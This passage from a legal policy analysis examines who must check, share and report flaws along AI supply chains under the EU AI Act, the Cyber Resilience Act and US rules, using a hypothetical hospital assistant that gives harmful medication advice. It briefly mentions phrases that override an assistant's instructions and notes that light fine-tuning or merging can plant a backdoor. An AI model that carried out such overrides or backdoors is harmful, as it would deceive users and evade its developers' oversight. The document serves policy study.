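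Competition law gives companies another reason for caution. Suppose several developers discover that the researcher's phrase works on all their models and agree not to release new ones until each has a fix. The agreement might protect users, but a court could also see it as rivals jointly holding back their products.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims and some other liability when they share information about cyber threats and defences. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), published by the law firm Wiley Rein, warned in early September that the law would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it, though renewal had wide support. It advised companies to check whether the law covered their plans and, if in doubt, to seek protection in contracts or in a programme's own rules.

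The law covers cyber threats, so its protection may not extend to every flaw in a model. A phrase that lets an attacker override an assistant's instructions might well count as a cyber threat, but a tendency to recommend too much ibuprofen probably would not, even though two developers who found it in both their models would have just as much reason to discuss it.

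## Who is legally responsible for checking and reporting?

Companies can usually choose whether to warn one another about a flaw, but the law requires some of them to share information, check components or report attacks. Suppose the hospital is in the European Union, and an accidental flaw in the base model leads the assistant to tell a patient to keep taking ibuprofen until the day of a knee operation. The patient bleeds heavily. EU law sets out duties between the companies behind the assistant, but most of those duties do not apply yet.

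### High-risk systems and the 2026 delay

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Here the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment. A system can also be high-risk because it is a medical device, or part of another product covered by the laws in Annex I, and an outside body must assess its safety.

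The legal duties depend largely on what the vendor says the assistant is for. An assistant that advises individual patients about their medicines could well be a medical device, while one that only finds leaflets probably isn't. If the assistant is not high-risk, its suppliers don't have to follow the rules for high-risk systems, even though a wrong answer could do the same harm.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

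| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers (AI Act, Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
| Reporting of attacks by manufacturers (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 |
| Duties between suppliers (AI Act, Article 25), for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 25, for medical devices and other products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on sale by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether an outside supplier's update to its own service would count as a change in the vendor's design.

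The duties could also shrink for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit many of the Act's requirements for those products, including Article 25.

### What suppliers owe the vendor

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or other component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its own duties. The European Union amended the paragraph in 2026 to cover AI models and made breaches punishable by fines.

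The vendor would need such an agreement with the company that provides the drug-interaction database. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that suppliers could disclose how they tested a component, what makes it perform worse and which security flaws it has. They could also announce updates without being asked, since a customer can't ask about a change it doesn't know about.

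Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, so the developers of the inference engine have no obligation to the vendor under it. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, and the volunteer's quantised copy is probably still one. So the article, read literally, would require the vendor to sign an agreement with an anonymous account on a model hub.

Schnurr points out that a provider cannot make an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. The operator of a web service that an agent finds during a task may not know that a high-risk system is using it. He therefore proposes that the duty apply only when a supplier has a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system. Each supplier would then collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on.

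This would be easier to apply, but the volunteer would not be covered at all. Article 25(4) also barely covers what suppliers further up the chain owe one another, so they would depend on ordinary contracts. Schnurr's reading would also narrow the duties of large technology companies. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that included his paper.

The hospital could become the provider under Article 25(1), for example by substantially modifying the assistant or putting its own name on it. If it puts its name on the assistant, a contract can allocate the duties differently, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*. When the provider changes, Article 25(2) requires the original one to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The original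 provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### What the base model's developer owes

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

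BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that a developer that releases a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence does not have to keep the documentation or inform builders, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The hospital's vendor might therefore get only the public summary of the training content, which is unlikely to mention a flaw in advice on ibuprofen.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use. To keep it, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the developer must also let users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, though the Commission allows some proportionate restrictions. A developer that tries to control risky modifications by contract could therefore have more duties than one that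 allows any modification.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guideline is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common estimate of the number of operations needed for training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Suppose the base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and the medical firm fine-tuned it on 100 million:

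original: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The firm used 1/150,000 of the computation used to train the original model. To reach the threshold of one third, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. If the firm could not find out or estimate the original amount, it would use a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* gives this as a third of 10²³ operations for most models, which is still about 7,000 times what the firm used. Merging and simple quantisation involve no training, so the volunteer would not become a provider either.

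The guideline spares small developers much paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger because a little fine-tuning or a single merge can add a backdoor. Even developers whose modifications exceed the computing threshold have to document only those modifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. Under the deadlines set out in *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within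 a month of the 72-hour notice for an incident. Manufacturers send these reports to a national response team and normally to ENISA at the same time.

The duty also covers products already on sale and those their makers no longer support, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. But the hospital's assistant is probably outside the Act. The Commission's July guidance distinguishes software that users install from software they only reach over the internet, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, and a website assistant belongs to the second group. The Act also excludes medical devices, and the patient's injury involved no attacker.

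The October attack on LiteLLM is closer to what the Act was written for. If LiteLLM counts as a commercial product on the EU market, BerriAI had to send its first warning within 24 hours of learning about the malicious release. It would not have had to report the exposed key that made the attack possible while it had no evidence that anyone had used it. ENISA plans to start accepting voluntary reports of near misses later.

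Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that support open-source projects, have to report from 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers will also have to exercise due diligence when they choose third-party components, a duty in Article 13(5) that Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* mentions. This is closer to a general duty to check suppliers than the reporting rules are. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in a shared component only if attackers exploited it in that manufacturer's own product.

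### Who owes what in the hospital's case

The table assumes that the assistant is a high-risk medical device.

| Participant | Main duty to check, share or report | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's developer | Information for builders and a training summary, now | A free licence removes the first |
| Medical firm and volunteer | Written agreement with the vendor, from August 2028 | Neither has any dealings with the vendor |
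| Model hub | None clearly in these rules for a hub that only hosts files | It decides for itself what to scan and remove |
| Inference engine's developers | Reports of attacks, if they sell it commercially | Harm without an attack does not count |
| Drug-interaction service | Written agreement with the vendor, from August 2028 | The two have to negotiate what is necessary |
| Vendor | Risk management, testing and monitoring, from August 2028 | It depends on what others disclose |
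| Hospital | Monitoring, and telling the vendor about serious incidents, from August 2028 | It cannot inspect the model |

For most high-risk systems, Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to a national authority and investigate them. Medical devices have their own rules for reporting injuries. Schnurr notes that Article 73 does not require others in the supply chain to help with the investigation, so the provider would have to rely on its agreements under Article 25(4). The provider might also lack the logs it needs, because it has to keep only the logs it controls, and the supplier of an outside API usually holds that API's logs.

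### The United States

No single US statute covers the security of AI supply chains, according to *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity?* from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The federal standards institute NIST publishes guidance on assessing suppliers and mapping dependencies, and CISA gives software buyers a list of questions to ask, but a private hospital does not have to use either.

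The government has more power as a customer. Its FedRAMP programme sets security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use, now including AI services. A separate certification scheme covers defence contractors, including those that supply parts of models.

Some state rules reach suppliers through their customers. In 2025, New York's financial regulator issued guidance that calls for financial institutions to confirm where training data came from and assess their vendors' AI controls. A bank in New York has to question its AI vendor, but the guidance does not give the vendor a right to answers from the base model's developer. California's 2025 privacy regulations require some businesses to have cybersecurity audits, and they also include provisions on vendor accountability.

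For a hospital, much would depend on its contract. FPF recommends terms that give customers notice of updates, a right to audit and a bill of materials. Few customers as small as a hospital could persuade a large model developer to accept all these terms, but their vendor might agree to them.

### How contracts move the cost, and what the patient can do

Schnurr draws on work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) on the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) connects AI supply chains with the older problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that each can blame someone else.

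They divide remedies into four kinds. Recourse stops a harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. The hospital can stop the harm within minutes by switching off the assistant. Repairing the base model is up to its developer, which has no dealings with the patient. Compensation is therefore the remedy the patient can most realistically demand.

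Contracts often decide who pays. Open licences usually offer a model without any warranty, and a vendor may cap its liability to a customer at one year's fees. If those fees are €60,000 and the hospital has to pay the patient €400,000, the hospital must cover the remaining €340,000 itself, for a flaw it could not have found.

Agent Liability EU's unsigned *EU AI Act Article 25 value chain responsibilities guide* argues that contracts can shift costs between companies but not their duties to regulators. The rule on renamed systems is at least a partial exception to this. The guide also points out that the original developer may have to compensate an injured person even if another company is the provider under the AI Act.

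That second point rests on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. An injured person can claim from the maker of the product and, in some cases, from the maker of a defective component. No contract between the companies can limit that claim, so the patient could sue the vendor for the full amount. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a vendor that builds their work into a product remains liable for it.

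The patient would still have to show that the assistant was defective and caused the injury. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. So the patient may not need to identify which model in the lineage introduced the flaw.

### The case against heavier duties upstream

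A volunteer who publishes a general-purpose tool cannot foresee that a hospital will use it, and lacks the resources to test it for every medical question. Schnurr warns that suppliers who face uncertain or excessive duties may withhold their components from high-risk uses, including medical ones where AI could do a lot of good. Broad requests for information could also crowd out the important ones. More than 170,000 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen. If the makers of 1% of them each sent Alibaba one question a year, it would receive about 1,700, or about seven every working day. Unlike Alibaba, a volunteer with a popular model could not hire people to answer them.

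The EU accepted much of this argument. *Recital 89* of the AI Act states that developers of open-source components other than general-purpose models should not have these duties towards companies that use their work, but encourages them to publish model cards. This has had little effect so far, judging by how sparse most model cards on Hugging Face still are.

The objection is strong against a duty to test for unknown uses, but much weaker against a duty to name a model's parents and the settings used to quantise it. The volunteer already knows these facts and can write them down in minutes. Such a duty would be hard to enforce against anonymous accounts, although a hub could require the information before accepting an upload. The AI Act instead puts the pressure on the vendor, which can choose a better-documented model if it cannot get the information it needs.

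### What this changes for joint evaluation

The new duties mainly improve access to information. From 2028, the vendor of a high-risk medical device can insist on information from the suppliers it has contracts with. The suppliers can still protect trade secrets, which may include the training data. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show such material to a trusted third party, which would check it and give the vendor only the result. If several suppliers used the same third party, it could examine parts of the chain that none of them can see alone. Companies can arrange this by contract, but Article 25(4) does not require it.

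Regulators in the European Union also divide the work. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems built on them. If the same company or group makes both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office supervises both, unless the system is a medical device. Different authorities would therefore oversee the hospital's assistant and its base model.

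Fines and compensation claims give the vendor a stronger reason to test, and the AI Act makes the vendor responsible for the risks of the whole assistant, including those that arise only when its parts are combined. But each vendor that builds on the same model has its own duty, and none has to share its test results or the cost of testing with the others. Even a supplier with a duty to disclose can't report a backdoor it doesn't know about.
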